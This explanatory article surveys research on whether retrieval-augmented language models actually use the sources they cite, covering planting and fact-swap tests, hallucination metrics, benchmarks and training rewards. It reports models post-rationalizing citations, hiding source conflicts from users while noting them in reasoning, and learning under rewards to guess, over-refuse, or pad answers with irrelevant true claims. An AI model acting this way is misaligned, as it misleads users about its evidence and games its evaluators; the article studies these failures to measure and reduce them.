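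Logs of what a system read help show whether an answer that its citations don't support came from the model's memory or from a page it read but didn't cite properly. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* analyzes about 14,000 conversations with search-enabled models from March and April 2025. Gemini wrote 34% of its responses without explicitly fetching any web page, and GPT-4o 24%, though some of those questions may not have needed a search. Perplexity's Sonar visited about ten relevant pages per question but cited only three or four, so a claim could have good support on a page it didn't cite. Google doesn't disclose which text Gemini reads before it writes an overview, so outside researchers can't make the same comparison for AI Overviews.

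## Whether the model used the source it cites

Even a complete log of what a model read would not show what it used to answer. A model can retrieve a page that gives the right year, produce the year from memory, and then cite the page. The answer matches the reference and the cited page supports it, so neither measure would detect that the model didn't use the page.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) calls a citation faithful if it meets three conditions: the model retrieved the cited document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement (source use). An ordinary support check covers the second condition. A model is post-rationalizing if it settles on an answer first and then finds a document to cite for it.

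In one of their examples, a user asks for the capital of Germany. Document 1 states that the capital is Berlin, and document 2 says that Berlin has the best nightlife. The model answers "Berlin". If it cites document 2, a support check will catch the mistake. If it cites document 1, it may have read the answer there, or it may have known the answer already and picked the document that agreed. The answer and citation are the same either way, so comparing the answer with the document doesn't show which happened.

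Some systems post-rationalize by design, because they write the whole answer and then run a separate search for pages to attach. For a model that writes its citations along with the answer, it takes an experiment to find out whether the model used the source it cites. Wallat and colleagues derive two predictions from their definition. If the relevant information in a cited document changes, the model should change its statement or get the answer from somewhere else. Adding irrelevant text should not change the citation as long as the answer stays the same.

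### The planting test

Wallat and colleagues tested the second prediction by planting words from the model's own answer in another passage:

1. The model answers a question from a set of passages, with citations.
2. The evaluator copies a few words of a cited statement and adds them to a passage that the model did not cite for that statement.
3. The model answers the question again, with the altered passage among the others.
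4. The evaluator checks whether the model now cites the altered passage.

The copied words were mostly short phrases such as "Emperor penguin", which state no fact on their own. If a model chooses citations for their information about the question, adding "Emperor penguin" to the end of a passage should not make the model cite it.

The model was Command R+, which has 104 billion parameters and which Cohere trained specifically to answer from retrieved text. It received five Wikipedia passages for each question from Natural Questions.

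| Where the words went | Model cited the altered passage |
|---|---|
| A passage it had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A passage it had cited for something else | 55% |
| A random passage | 12% |

Wallat and colleagues summarize this as post-rationalization in up to 57% of citations. The 57% is how often Command R+ cited a passage that the researchers had altered to attract a citation, in the condition where this worked best. The test did not measure how many of the model's ordinary citations were unfaithful. The 57% also leaves out the 30% to 37% of tests in which the original statement did not reappear in the new answer. Counting those as tests in which the model did not cite the altered passage would lower the figure to between 36% and 40%.

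### Subtracting the rate without planting

A citation can change for reasons unrelated to the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, therefore added a control, in which the model gets the same passages without those words:

effect of planting = rate of citing the passage with the words − rate without them

Khan and Bhuyan used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, and inserted four words at a time. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon that had nothing to do with him. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still there.

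For passages that the search returned but the model did not cite, the control rate is zero by construction. Removing the four words restores the original input, and Khan and Bhuyan ran the model without randomness, so it repeats its original answer. The effect of planting was 14.0% on Natural Questions (NQ), 9.1% on QAMPARI, whose questions have several answers each, 14.8% on HAGRID and 2.9% on RAGTruth. The first three use Wikipedia passages, while RAGTruth uses other web text and has longer answers. The experiment cannot show which difference lowered the rate, but it does show that a model's rate depends on the dataset.

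These figures are far below 57%. The models differ in size and training, and the citation format probably matters too. Khan and Bhuyan required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model had to drop its original citation to cite the altered passage. Command R+ could cite several documents for one statement and might have added another.

The control made the most difference for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. When Khan and Bhuyan counted a citation anywhere in the new answer, the rate without the planted words was 100%, because the researchers had selected only passages that the answer already cited. Planting the words lowered the rate to between 79% and 90%, which would have looked like widespread post-rationalization without the control. When they counted only citations on the sentence that the words came from, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage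 points, although three of the four datasets had too few questions of this kind for a reliable estimate.

A control matters even more for commercial systems, whose output varies between runs. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, saved the searches of an agent running on GPT-5.4 and had the model regenerate only the final answer. With identical input, the model changed whether it cited a particular page 15% of the time. An evaluator who ran a planting test only once on such an agent would mistake some of this variation for an effect of the planted words. A page also received an average of 0.5 more citations per answer when the same facts were laid out with headings and lists instead of plain paragraphs.

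### What a moved citation shows

Khan and Bhuyan point out that their results can also be read as the model following instructions. It was told to answer only from the passages, and the altered passage does now contain words from the answer. If an evaluator adds "footbridge opened in 1962" to a page about the steel in the Marrow Lane footbridge, that page now gives the opening year, and a model that cites it has arguably done nothing wrong. The fragment about Heath Ledger is harder to defend as a source because it doesn't name the role. Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how many of their cases were of each kind.

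The test also provides little evidence of where the original answer came from. The model may well have taken Ledger's name from the article about him the first time. The moved citation shows that matching words can determine which passage the model cites, so the citation is weak evidence of where the answer came from.

Research on the inner workings of a similar model supports this. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct simple questions with either a supporting document or an irrelevant one. They copied internal activations from one run into the other and measured how this changed the model's tendency to start a citation. That tendency depended heavily on whether the document mentioned the same entity as the question, such as Uganda in a question about its capital. If the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from it, the activations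 at the answer itself ("Kampala") should have been among the most important, but they weren't. The study tested one model with one document at a time and did not trace how the model produced the answer, so it does not show that answering and citing are separate processes.

### Search agents trained on correct answers

Developers often train search agents by rewarding final answers that match a reference. Khan and Bhuyan tested whether this training also improves citations. They compared three agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model their developers started from. The table shows each agent's planting effect minus the original model's, in percentage points, so a negative number is an improvement.

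| Dataset | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | −1.2 | +0.1 | +0.7 |
| QAMPARI | +4.3 | −1.6 | +3.1 |
| HAGRID | −0.9 | −1.2 | +3.8 |
| RAGTruth | +1.3 | +0.8 | +3.0 |

None of the agents clearly improved. The only difference too large to attribute to chance was a decline in R-Search's performance on RAGTruth. This is expected, since the training gave an agent full reward for a right answer even when it cited the wrong passage.

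The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 7 points, which on NQ would halve the original model's rate of 14%. The results rule out a large improvement, but the experiment could easily have missed a modest one, such as a drop from 14% to 11%.

The agents also worked under unfamiliar conditions. Khan and Bhuyan gave every model the same five passages and did not let it search, so that differences in searching would not affect the comparison. An agent that would normally have searched again could only answer or decline. Search-R1 declined 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model, and the questions it did answer may not be typical. All four models have about 7 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to large commercial agents that run live searches.

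### Changing a fact in the source

Wallat and colleagues also predicted that a change in the document should affect the answer, which leads to a more direct test of where an answer came from. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took a number that appeared in both the answer and the passages, usually a year, replaced it with a false one in every passage, and asked the question again. A model that gives the new number must have used the passages, while one that repeats the old number has relied on memory.

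When altered passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 1967. But when altered passages gave 1866 for the start of the Seljuk Empire, it answered 1037, the correct year, and cited two passages that no longer gave that year. Across six open models with up to 14 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims that the test could classify came from the model's memory rather than the passages. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory had a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages. A citation is therefore almost no help in telling whether a claim came from memory.

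The test is easy to get wrong. Abbas and colleagues at first changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so a passage's title could still contain the correct year. Fixing this cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 18.7% to 8.2%.

The rate also depends on how believable the false number is. For the same model, it was 4.6% when the false year was 2 to 5 years off, 8.2% at 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. Rejecting a date that is two centuries off is reasonable, so the smallest change gives the fairest estimate. Even then, the test shows only whether the model follows its memory or the passages when the two conflict. When they agree, as in the Berlin example, either might have been enough to produce the answer, so there may be no single cause.

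### Answering with and without the evidence

Another approach keeps the passages unchanged and compares the model's answers with and without them. *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (Elchafei, Swain and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, Facet-RAG, which uses a model to split each question into smaller ones. The system under test then answers each smaller question in three ways: from the retrieved passages only, from memory only, and from both.

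Elchafei and colleagues ran this on medical questions and on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from Wikipedia. The table averages the results for GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama-3-8B, all fairly old models.

| Result | Label | Medical | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory alone fails, passages alone succeed | Evidence helpful | 38.1% | 37.6% |
| Passages alone fail, an answer using memory succeeds | Evidence overridden | 28.4% | 42.3% |
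| All three succeed | Evidence robust | 19.0% | 13.6% |
| No relevant passage, or none that supports the answer | Failure or misalignment | 14.5% | 6.5% |

The "helpful" cases are the best evidence that the model used its sources, since it needed the passages to get the answer right. In the "robust" cases, as in the Berlin example, the model could have used either the passages or its memory, and the comparison can't show which.

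Elchafei and colleagues conclude from the "overridden" cases that models often ignore good evidence. But the label requires only that the search found passages on the topic and that the model failed when it had to rely on them, so the passages may not have contained the answer. One of the smaller questions was whether the football player Billy Vessels won the Heisman Trophy. The model declined to answer from the passages alone, but when it could also use its memory, it correctly said that he won in 1952. The passage that best supported this answer scored only 0.10 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the model may have been filling a gap rather than overriding evidence. Checking first whether the passages were sufficient, as Joren and colleagues did, would distinguish these cases. Facet-RAG also doesn't evaluate citations, so it can show that the passages as a whole made a difference, but not that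 the cited one did.

### When the citation supports the claim anyway

A reader who can confirm 1962 on page A may not care whether the model got the year from that page or from its training. People often cite a source for something they already knew, and few people consider that dishonest if the source supports the claim.

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gives this view a more formal basis. It distinguishes corroborative sources, which support a statement, from contributive sources, which caused the model to produce it. It lists question answering and fact-checking among the uses that need only corroborative sources, while debugging a model needs both kinds. The contributive sources it considers are mainly training data, but *ContextCite* (2024) applies the same distinction to text supplied with the question.

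Using a source can also make an answer worse. *FutureBench* (2026) describes cases in which OpenAI's o4-mini answered correctly without any supplied text, then switched to a false answer planted in the text. In one, it replaced Xavier Becerra with Julian Castro. The researchers selected 31 such cases and asked the model again, this time for an explanation. It gave the false answer in 27 and never mentioned a conflict. These false answers still meet the definition of source use, as would repeating the date in the old leaflet.

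Whether a model used its source matters most when its memory is wrong. Suppose a museum charges $8, and two systems both answer "$8" and cite the museum's page. One takes the price from the page, while the other produces it from memory. Their answers get the same scores for correctness and support. If the museum then raises the price to $10 and updates the page, the first system will answer "$10", while the second will still answer "$8" and cite a page that contradicts it. A test of source use could have shown which system relied on memory before the price changed.

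Abbas and colleagues' experiment comes close to simulating this. After the passages were changed, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still gave the original number 13.2% of the time for claims where it could give that number without any passages, and 2.9% of the time for claims where it could not. Most of the time, it followed the passages even when it could give the original answer without them. So the risk that a model will ignore what it retrieves is greatest on questions it can answer without search, but a high score without search does not show that it will.

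A support check should catch the museum error once the page and the answer disagree. But the four natural language inference models that Abbas and colleagues used as automatic checks were little or no better than chance at telling claims from memory apart from claims taken from the passages. Abbas and colleagues suggest that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That is a good explanation for ordinary passages, but they had removed the original number from every passage in this experiment, so a competent judge should have rejected the claims from memory. The result is stronger evidence that these judges are weak than that support checks are limited.

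Whether the model used the source it cites also matters when the retrieved pages disagree. If a model would answer 1961 without searching when asked what year the footbridge opened, it may cite the leaflet, which gives that year, and ignore page A, which gives a different one. A reader who checks the citation will find that it supports the claim, but won't learn that the search also returned a different year, or that the model chose the year it would have given without searching.

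Newer and larger models usually follow the documents they receive, but less often once they have committed to an answer. In almost every test in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), Claude and GPT-5.5 followed at least 95% of the documents that contradicted what they had learned in training. When they had to answer before seeing the document, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. This could particularly affect search agents, which often search to confirm a guess, according to *LiveBrowseComp*. Whether a model is wrong to resist a document depends on whether the document or the model's memory is correct.

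Telling the user about the conflict would help in either case, but models don't always do so. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) reports that Gemini and two open models noted such conflicts substantially more often in their reasoning than in their explanations to the user.

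## Choosing or combining the two measures, in reports and in training

Testing whether a model used its sources requires extra runs with altered evidence, so most published hallucination rates measure correctness, support or a mix of the two. Developers also use these scores as rewards in training, and the model then learns whatever behavior raises the score, even if it is unwanted.

### Which measure should lead

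The argument for measuring correctness is that people ask questions to get true answers, and a support score doesn't measure how often they get them. The answer "1961", for example, is fully supported by the old Marrow Lane leaflet but is still wrong. A carefully checked reference answer is a better guide to the truth than what a search returns, so the headline rate should count matches with the reference. But this argument also depends on the questions with reference answers resembling the ones people ask, and mostly they don't. A developer can measure correctness on thousands of trivia questions and learn little about how often the product misleads people about their benefits.

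One argument for measuring support is that most real questions have no reference answer, whereas a judge can compare any answer with the retrieved text. Readers can also repeat the check by opening the links, but they have to take a benchmark score on trust. The strongest objection is that a false answer can still count as supported if the retrieved text makes the same false claim.

A system can score much higher on support than on correctness. Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGChecker*, compared each claim in eight systems' answers with both the retrieved passages and a reference answer, using 4,162 questions from ten fields. In the system with the best support score, the passages supported 95.9% of claims, but only 60.6% counted as correct. The gap overstates the number of false claims, because a true detail that the reference answer leaves out also counts as incorrect.

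Reporting both scores is useful because each check misses errors the other catches. A grader comparing an answer with the reference "1962" ignores an invented designer, and a judge checking it against the leaflet accepts the leaflet's wrong year. But evaluators can report both only for questions with a reference answer, the same narrow set that correctness alone covers. A developer can also advertise whichever score looks better. On a benchmark, reporting both still seems the best choice, since the answers and passages are already available and adding a support check only requires running the judge. For ordinary chatbot traffic, the practical options are a support check and a new fact-check on the web.

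### Strict and lenient rules

An evaluator who runs both checks on the same answers can combine the results into one verdict. Under a strict rule, an answer passes only if it is correct and fully supported. Oumi used this rule to get its 39% figure for Google's AI Overviews. Under a lenient rule, a claim counts as a hallucination only if it is both unsupported and incorrect.

LatticeFlow, a company that sells AI evaluation software, has a metric called *RAG Hallucination* that follows the lenient rule. It cites *RAGChecker*, which defines hallucination the same way. A judge model checks whether the retrieved evidence supports each claim, then compares the unsupported claims with the reference answer. A claim scores 1 if it fails both checks, 0.5 if it is unsupported but partly correct, and 0 otherwise.

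The two rules agree on only two of the five footbridge answers:

| | Retrieved | Answer | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | "1962" | Pass | No hallucination |
| 2 | B only | "1962" | Fail: unsupported | No hallucination: correct |
| 3 | B only | "1961" | Fail: incorrect | No hallucination: supported |
| 4 | A | "1964" | Fail: both | Hallucination |
| 5 | A | "1962, designed by Anna Berg" | Fail: designer unsupported | One of two claims is a hallucination |

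The strict rule fails 80% of the answers. The lenient rule gives a hallucination rate of 30%, averaged over answers. The claim that Berg designed the bridge counts as a hallucination even if it is true, because the reference gives only the year. If the evaluator applied the lenient rule to whole answers instead of claims, answer 5 would match the reference and the rate would fall to 20%.

LatticeFlow argues that a correct claim from the model's memory can still be useful, while a claim that is both unsupported and wrong misleads the user. It treats a supported but incorrect claim as a different kind of error. This distinction helps a developer decide whether to fix the model or the search, but a user who is told "1961" is misled whichever one caused the error.

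The choice of rule can reverse the ranking of models. The rates below are shares of claims, calculated from Ru and colleagues' results for three models that answered from the same search system's passages.

| Model | Incorrect | Unsupported | Fails strict rule | Hallucination by lenient rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 38.0% | 7.1% | 39.4% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 39.4% | 4.1% | 40.2% | 3.3% |
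| Mixtral 8x7B | 46.9% | 4.8% | 47.7% | 4.0% |

GPT-4 made the fewest incorrect claims but had the highest hallucination rate under the lenient rule, which does not count incorrect claims that the passages support. The other two models made more claims of that kind. Ru and colleagues conclude that the open models tended to rely on the passages uncritically. Even for GPT-4, about nine in ten of the supported but incorrect claims came from passages that also contained part of the reference answer, so filtering out irrelevant passages would not remove most of them.

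A better search system can also lower the lenient rate without making answers much more accurate. When Ru and colleagues replaced a keyword search with a stronger neural one, GPT-4's hallucination rate fell from 8.7% to 5.7%, but its share of correct claims rose only from 61.0% to 62.0%.

### Separate scores in LiveRAG

The LiveRAG challenge, held in 2025 for the information-retrieval conference SIGIR, gave each system two scores. In two hours, 25 teams answered 500 machine-written questions (Carmel, Filice and colleagues, 2025, *SIGIR 2025*). Every team searched the same 15 million web documents and wrote its answers with the same model, Falcon3-10B-Instruct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the answers.

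Correctness runs from −1 to 2. It combines how much of the reference answer the response covers with how much of the response bears on the question. Faithfulness runs from −1 to 1:

faithfulness = (supported claims − contradicted claims) / all claims

A claim that the passages neither support nor contradict adds nothing to the formula's numerator. But *RAGtifier* (2025), one team's paper, gives a scale on which −1 means that no part of the answer is supported. The published results seem to fit that scale better. A team called BagBag scored −0.91, which under the formula would require nearly all its claims to contradict the passages.

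BagBag cut and summarized its passages aggressively before giving them to the model. BagBag and a team from the University of Ioannina both scored about 0.69 on correctness, and the Ioannina team scored 0.46 on faithfulness. Correctness alone would have made the two systems look equivalent.

The Ioannina team's paper, *TopClustRAG at SIGIR 2025 LiveRAG Challenge* (2025), reports that the team's system replied "I don't know" to 109 questions and scored zero on both scales for each. Its averages on the questions it answered were therefore about 0.88 for correctness and 0.59 for faithfulness. Declining scores lower than a good answer but higher than a wrong or unsupported one, so a system unsure of its evidence has some reason to decline.

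Reporting the scores separately also reveals improvements that correctness alone would miss. *RAGentA* (Besrour, He and colleagues, 2025) adds steps that filter documents, attach citations and look for missing information. It scored 0.70 on faithfulness, compared with 0.64 for a simpler system that started with the same documents, while correctness was nearly the same (0.835 compared with 0.826).

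Carmel and colleagues say that both scores counted toward the final result, but their leaderboard ranks teams by correctness. They also used correctness to pick 13 teams for human review, and the reviewers rated coverage, relevance and writing quality, not whether the retrieved evidence supported the answers.

### GaRAGe

Support from a retrieved passage means less if the passage is outdated or off topic. In *GaRAGe*, Sorodoc, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had professional annotators label more than 35,000 passages retrieved for 2,366 questions. The annotators marked which passages were relevant and wrote long answers with citations. For 427 questions, they judged the passages inadequate and decided that a system should decline to answer.

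The benchmark first measures how many responses address the request without a major problem, judged against the human answer. It then measures how many are also fully supported, either by any passage or by relevant passages only. GPT-4o judged the responses for these measures.

| Model | Adequate | Fully supported | Adequate and supported | Adequate and supported by relevant passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
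| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 62.9% | 59.3% | 52.9% |
| Nova Pro | 87.8% | 74.5% | 66.6% | 60.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.1% | 68.5% | 64.7% | 48.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 84.9% | 81.1% | 70.5% | 59.4% |

GPT-4o had the highest share of adequate responses among these four models but the lowest share of fully supported ones. If the two properties were independent, 58.2% of its responses would have both, and 59.3% did. Nova Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash are also near independence, so for these three models full support does little to predict whether a response is adequate. It predicts more for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where 94% of fully supported responses were adequate, compared with 68% of the rest.

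Claude 3.5 Sonnet's combined score fell by almost 16 points when only relevant passages counted. Sorodoc and colleagues take such drops as a sign that models summarize whatever they receive instead of selecting what is useful. Scores were lower on fast-changing topics than on static ones (51.7% versus 65.3% for Nova Pro).

The benchmark scores citations by comparing the passages a model cites with those cited in the human answer. The highest F1 was 58.9%. This probably understates citation quality, because a model loses credit for citing a good passage that the annotator didn't use.

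Models rarely declined to answer when the passages were inadequate. GPT-4o did best. It declined 31.1% of the questions it should have and wrongly declined 2.3% of the others. These are 2024 models, and newer ones may do better.

### What an average conceals

Trust-Score condenses several measures into one number. Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, define it as

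Trust-Score = (refusal F1 + correctness F1 + citation F1) / 3

Refusal F1 is high if the model declines the questions whose answers aren't in the documents and answers the rest. Citation F1 combines ALCE's citation recall and precision. Correctness F1 counts only reference claims that the documents contain, so a model gains nothing by supplying the others from memory.

By this definition, a model that receives only the leaflet should decline to say when the footbridge opened, because the leaflet doesn't contain the reference answer. Both "1962" and "1961" count as failures. Penalizing "1962" follows from the goal of using only the documents, but penalizing "1961" is harsh, since the model can't know that the leaflet is wrong.

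A model that scores 0.9 for refusals, 0.3 for correctness and 0.6 for citations has a Trust-Score of 0.6, and so does a model that scores 0.6 on all three. Someone choosing between them would want to know that the first is much less likely to give the right answer.

The same thing happens if we average the LiveRAG scores. The Johns Hopkins team HLTCOE scored 1.07 for correctness and 0.34 for faithfulness, and AugmentRAG-TUD scored 0.53 and 0.66. After rescaling both measures to run from 0 to 1, the averages are nearly equal, at 0.68 and 0.67, although AugmentRAG-TUD had the lowest correctness score in its session. Without rescaling, the averages are 0.71 and 0.59, because the correctness scale is wider and so gets more weight. Any average therefore sets how much correctness counts relative to support, even if nobody chose that weighting deliberately.

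### Rewarding a match with the reference

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each question several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the behavior in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. According to *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), search agents usually receive a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise.

This reward does not depend on how the agent used its evidence. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, describe four agents that all correctly answer "1945" and get the full reward. One cites two independent sources, and another cites three pages derived from one source. A third ignores a conflicting page, and a fourth cites that page as support.

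They also examined 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao, all of which had passed a correctness check. In 33.2% of them, the cited pages traced back to a single source. Another 10.5% had no valid citation or only one supporting source. An ordinary support check would pass many of these answers, because each copy of a page supports the claim.

A reward of 0 for both wrong answers and refusals also teaches agents to guess. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward and tested it on questions whose supporting passages they had deleted. It declined to answer 47% of these questions before training and 3% to 14% after 100 training steps, depending on the run.

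Their alternative reward also depends on whether the search found the passage that states the answer:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, passage found | 1 |
| Correct answer, passage not found | α, between 0 and 1 |
| Declines after the researchers deleted the passage | 1 |
| Declines although the passage was available | 0 |
| Wrong answer | −λ |

Once an agent has found the passage, answering raises its expected reward only if its chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), the threshold derived earlier for benchmarks that penalize wrong answers. The reward doesn't require the answer to follow from the passage, so the agent could find the passage, answer from memory and still earn the full point.

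Yang and colleagues also gave agents extra practice and a bonus for finding evidence. They then added eight paraphrased copies of a false claim to the document collection. Their agents based on Qwen2.5-7B switched to the false answer on about 30% of the questions they had previously answered correctly. This rate was 30 to 44 percentage points lower than the rates for seven existing agents.

Rewards can also target how a model uses its sources. In Khan and Bhuyan's tests, training on correct answers alone did not clearly improve source use. *Search-G1* (2026) estimates how sensitive an answer is to deleting the evidence, and rewards reliance on the evidence only when the model could not have answered from memory.

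### VERITAS

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, measured an agent's faithfulness at three points. They checked whether each search query followed from the agent's reasoning, whether the reasoning after each search made proper use of the results, and whether the final answer appeared in the reasoning just before it.

The agents were weakest at using the search results. On HotpotQA, Search-R1 and DeSA-7B answered similar shares of questions correctly, 43.3% and 42.4%. Search-R1 used the results properly 56.4% of the time and DeSA-7B only 16.0%, a difference that can't be seen from their correctness scores.

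Zhou and colleagues then developed a training method called VERITAS, which adds two small terms to the reward:

reward = correct answer + 0.05 × proper use of results + 0.02 × answer appears in reasoning

They left out a reward for the search queries because the agents they had tested mostly did well on that measure. A smaller model, trained on verdicts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged how the agents used the search results, and its verdicts matched a person's on 91 of 100 examples. The table shows averages over seven benchmarks for agents trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model.

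| Measure | Search-R1 | Added reward for using results | Both added rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 43.1% | 44.7% | 44.5% |
| Proper use of results | 60.8% | 69.7% | 69.3% |
| Answer appears in reasoning | 80.8% | 86.9% | 87.0% |
| Query follows from reasoning | 84.6% | 84.2% | 85.6% |

The gain in accuracy is small but repeatable: three training runs reached 44.2%, 44.6% and 44.5%. The gain in the use of search results is larger but less certain, because the model that supplied the reward apparently also scored the finished agents, which may partly have learned to produce what that model scores highly. None of the measures tests whether the retrieved text caused the answer.

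Zhou and colleagues conclude that rewarding faithful reasoning doesn't reduce accuracy, but this result depended on careful tuning. Accuracy fell when they raised the weight of either added reward above 0.05. They also had to reward only correct answers at first, then introduce the new rewards gradually. When they rewarded the use of search results from the start, the score for using results reached 76.6%, but accuracy was 43.3%, about the same as Search-R1's. With the gradual approach, the score for using results was about seven points lower and accuracy was 1.4 points higher.

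Zhao and colleagues instead removed correctness from the reward. They kept each question's retrieved pages fixed and rewarded a model only for how well it cited sources and handled disagreements between them. The model's average rating from a separate judge rose from 2.83 to 4.19 on a seven-point scale. Since the reward never used a reference answer, the rise doesn't show that the answers became more accurate.

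### Learning to say less

A reward based on the share of claims that pass a check encourages a model to make only safe claims. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) studied this with Llama-3.1-8B. The model answered from memory, and a checker looked up each claim on Google. The incentive is the same when a judge instead checks claims against retrieved text.

They first trained the model on whichever of ten responses had the highest share of correct claims. That share rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of correct claims per response fell from 23.5 to 17.5. Next they trained it on pairs of responses, one more accurate than the other, and kept the lengths within about 10% of each other so that the model couldn't learn to write less. The number of correct claims rose to 25.7, but a GPT-4o judge preferred the new responses to the original model's only 37.8%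 of the time.

For reinforcement learning, they tried a reward with three parts:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ · B

Here F is the number of correct claims, T is the total number of claims, and B is 1 if a judge prefers the response over the original model's and 0 if not. The second term rewards detail, and the third discourages irrelevant material.

| Reward | Share of claims correct | Correct claims per response | Preferred to original |
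|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Chen and colleagues warn that training on accuracy alone makes answers much shorter, but this table shows a different problem. With the accuracy reward, the model made fewer claims in total but more correct ones, some of them irrelevant to the question. Rewarding detail made this problem worse. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes said he was an immigration attorney, then listed many true facts about immigration law. Adding the preference judge largely fixed this and lowered accuracy by less than two points. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a similar preference reward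 with a penalty for excessive length.

A model can also say less by refusing to answer, and a small penalty for errors can cause this by accident. A common training method takes the reward for each attempt at a question, subtracts the group's average reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If every attempt fails, some by declining and some by answering wrongly, the size of the penalty cancels out. A penalty of 0.1 then pushes the model toward declining as strongly as a penalty of 10. With a penalty of 0.1, Yang and colleagues' agents came to decline 61% to 79% of answerable questions within 50 training steps. Omitting the division made the size of the penalty matter again.

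Song and colleagues tried to prevent excessive refusals by training models on 19,000 pairs of good and bad responses. Some bad responses answered without adequate documents, while others refused when the documents were adequate. The trained models beat the comparison methods on Trust-Score in 26 of 27 combinations of model and dataset. But on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need long answers, correctness clearly improved for only two of nine models. Song and colleagues attribute the mixed results to the comparison models' use of memory, which can raise their correctness scores.
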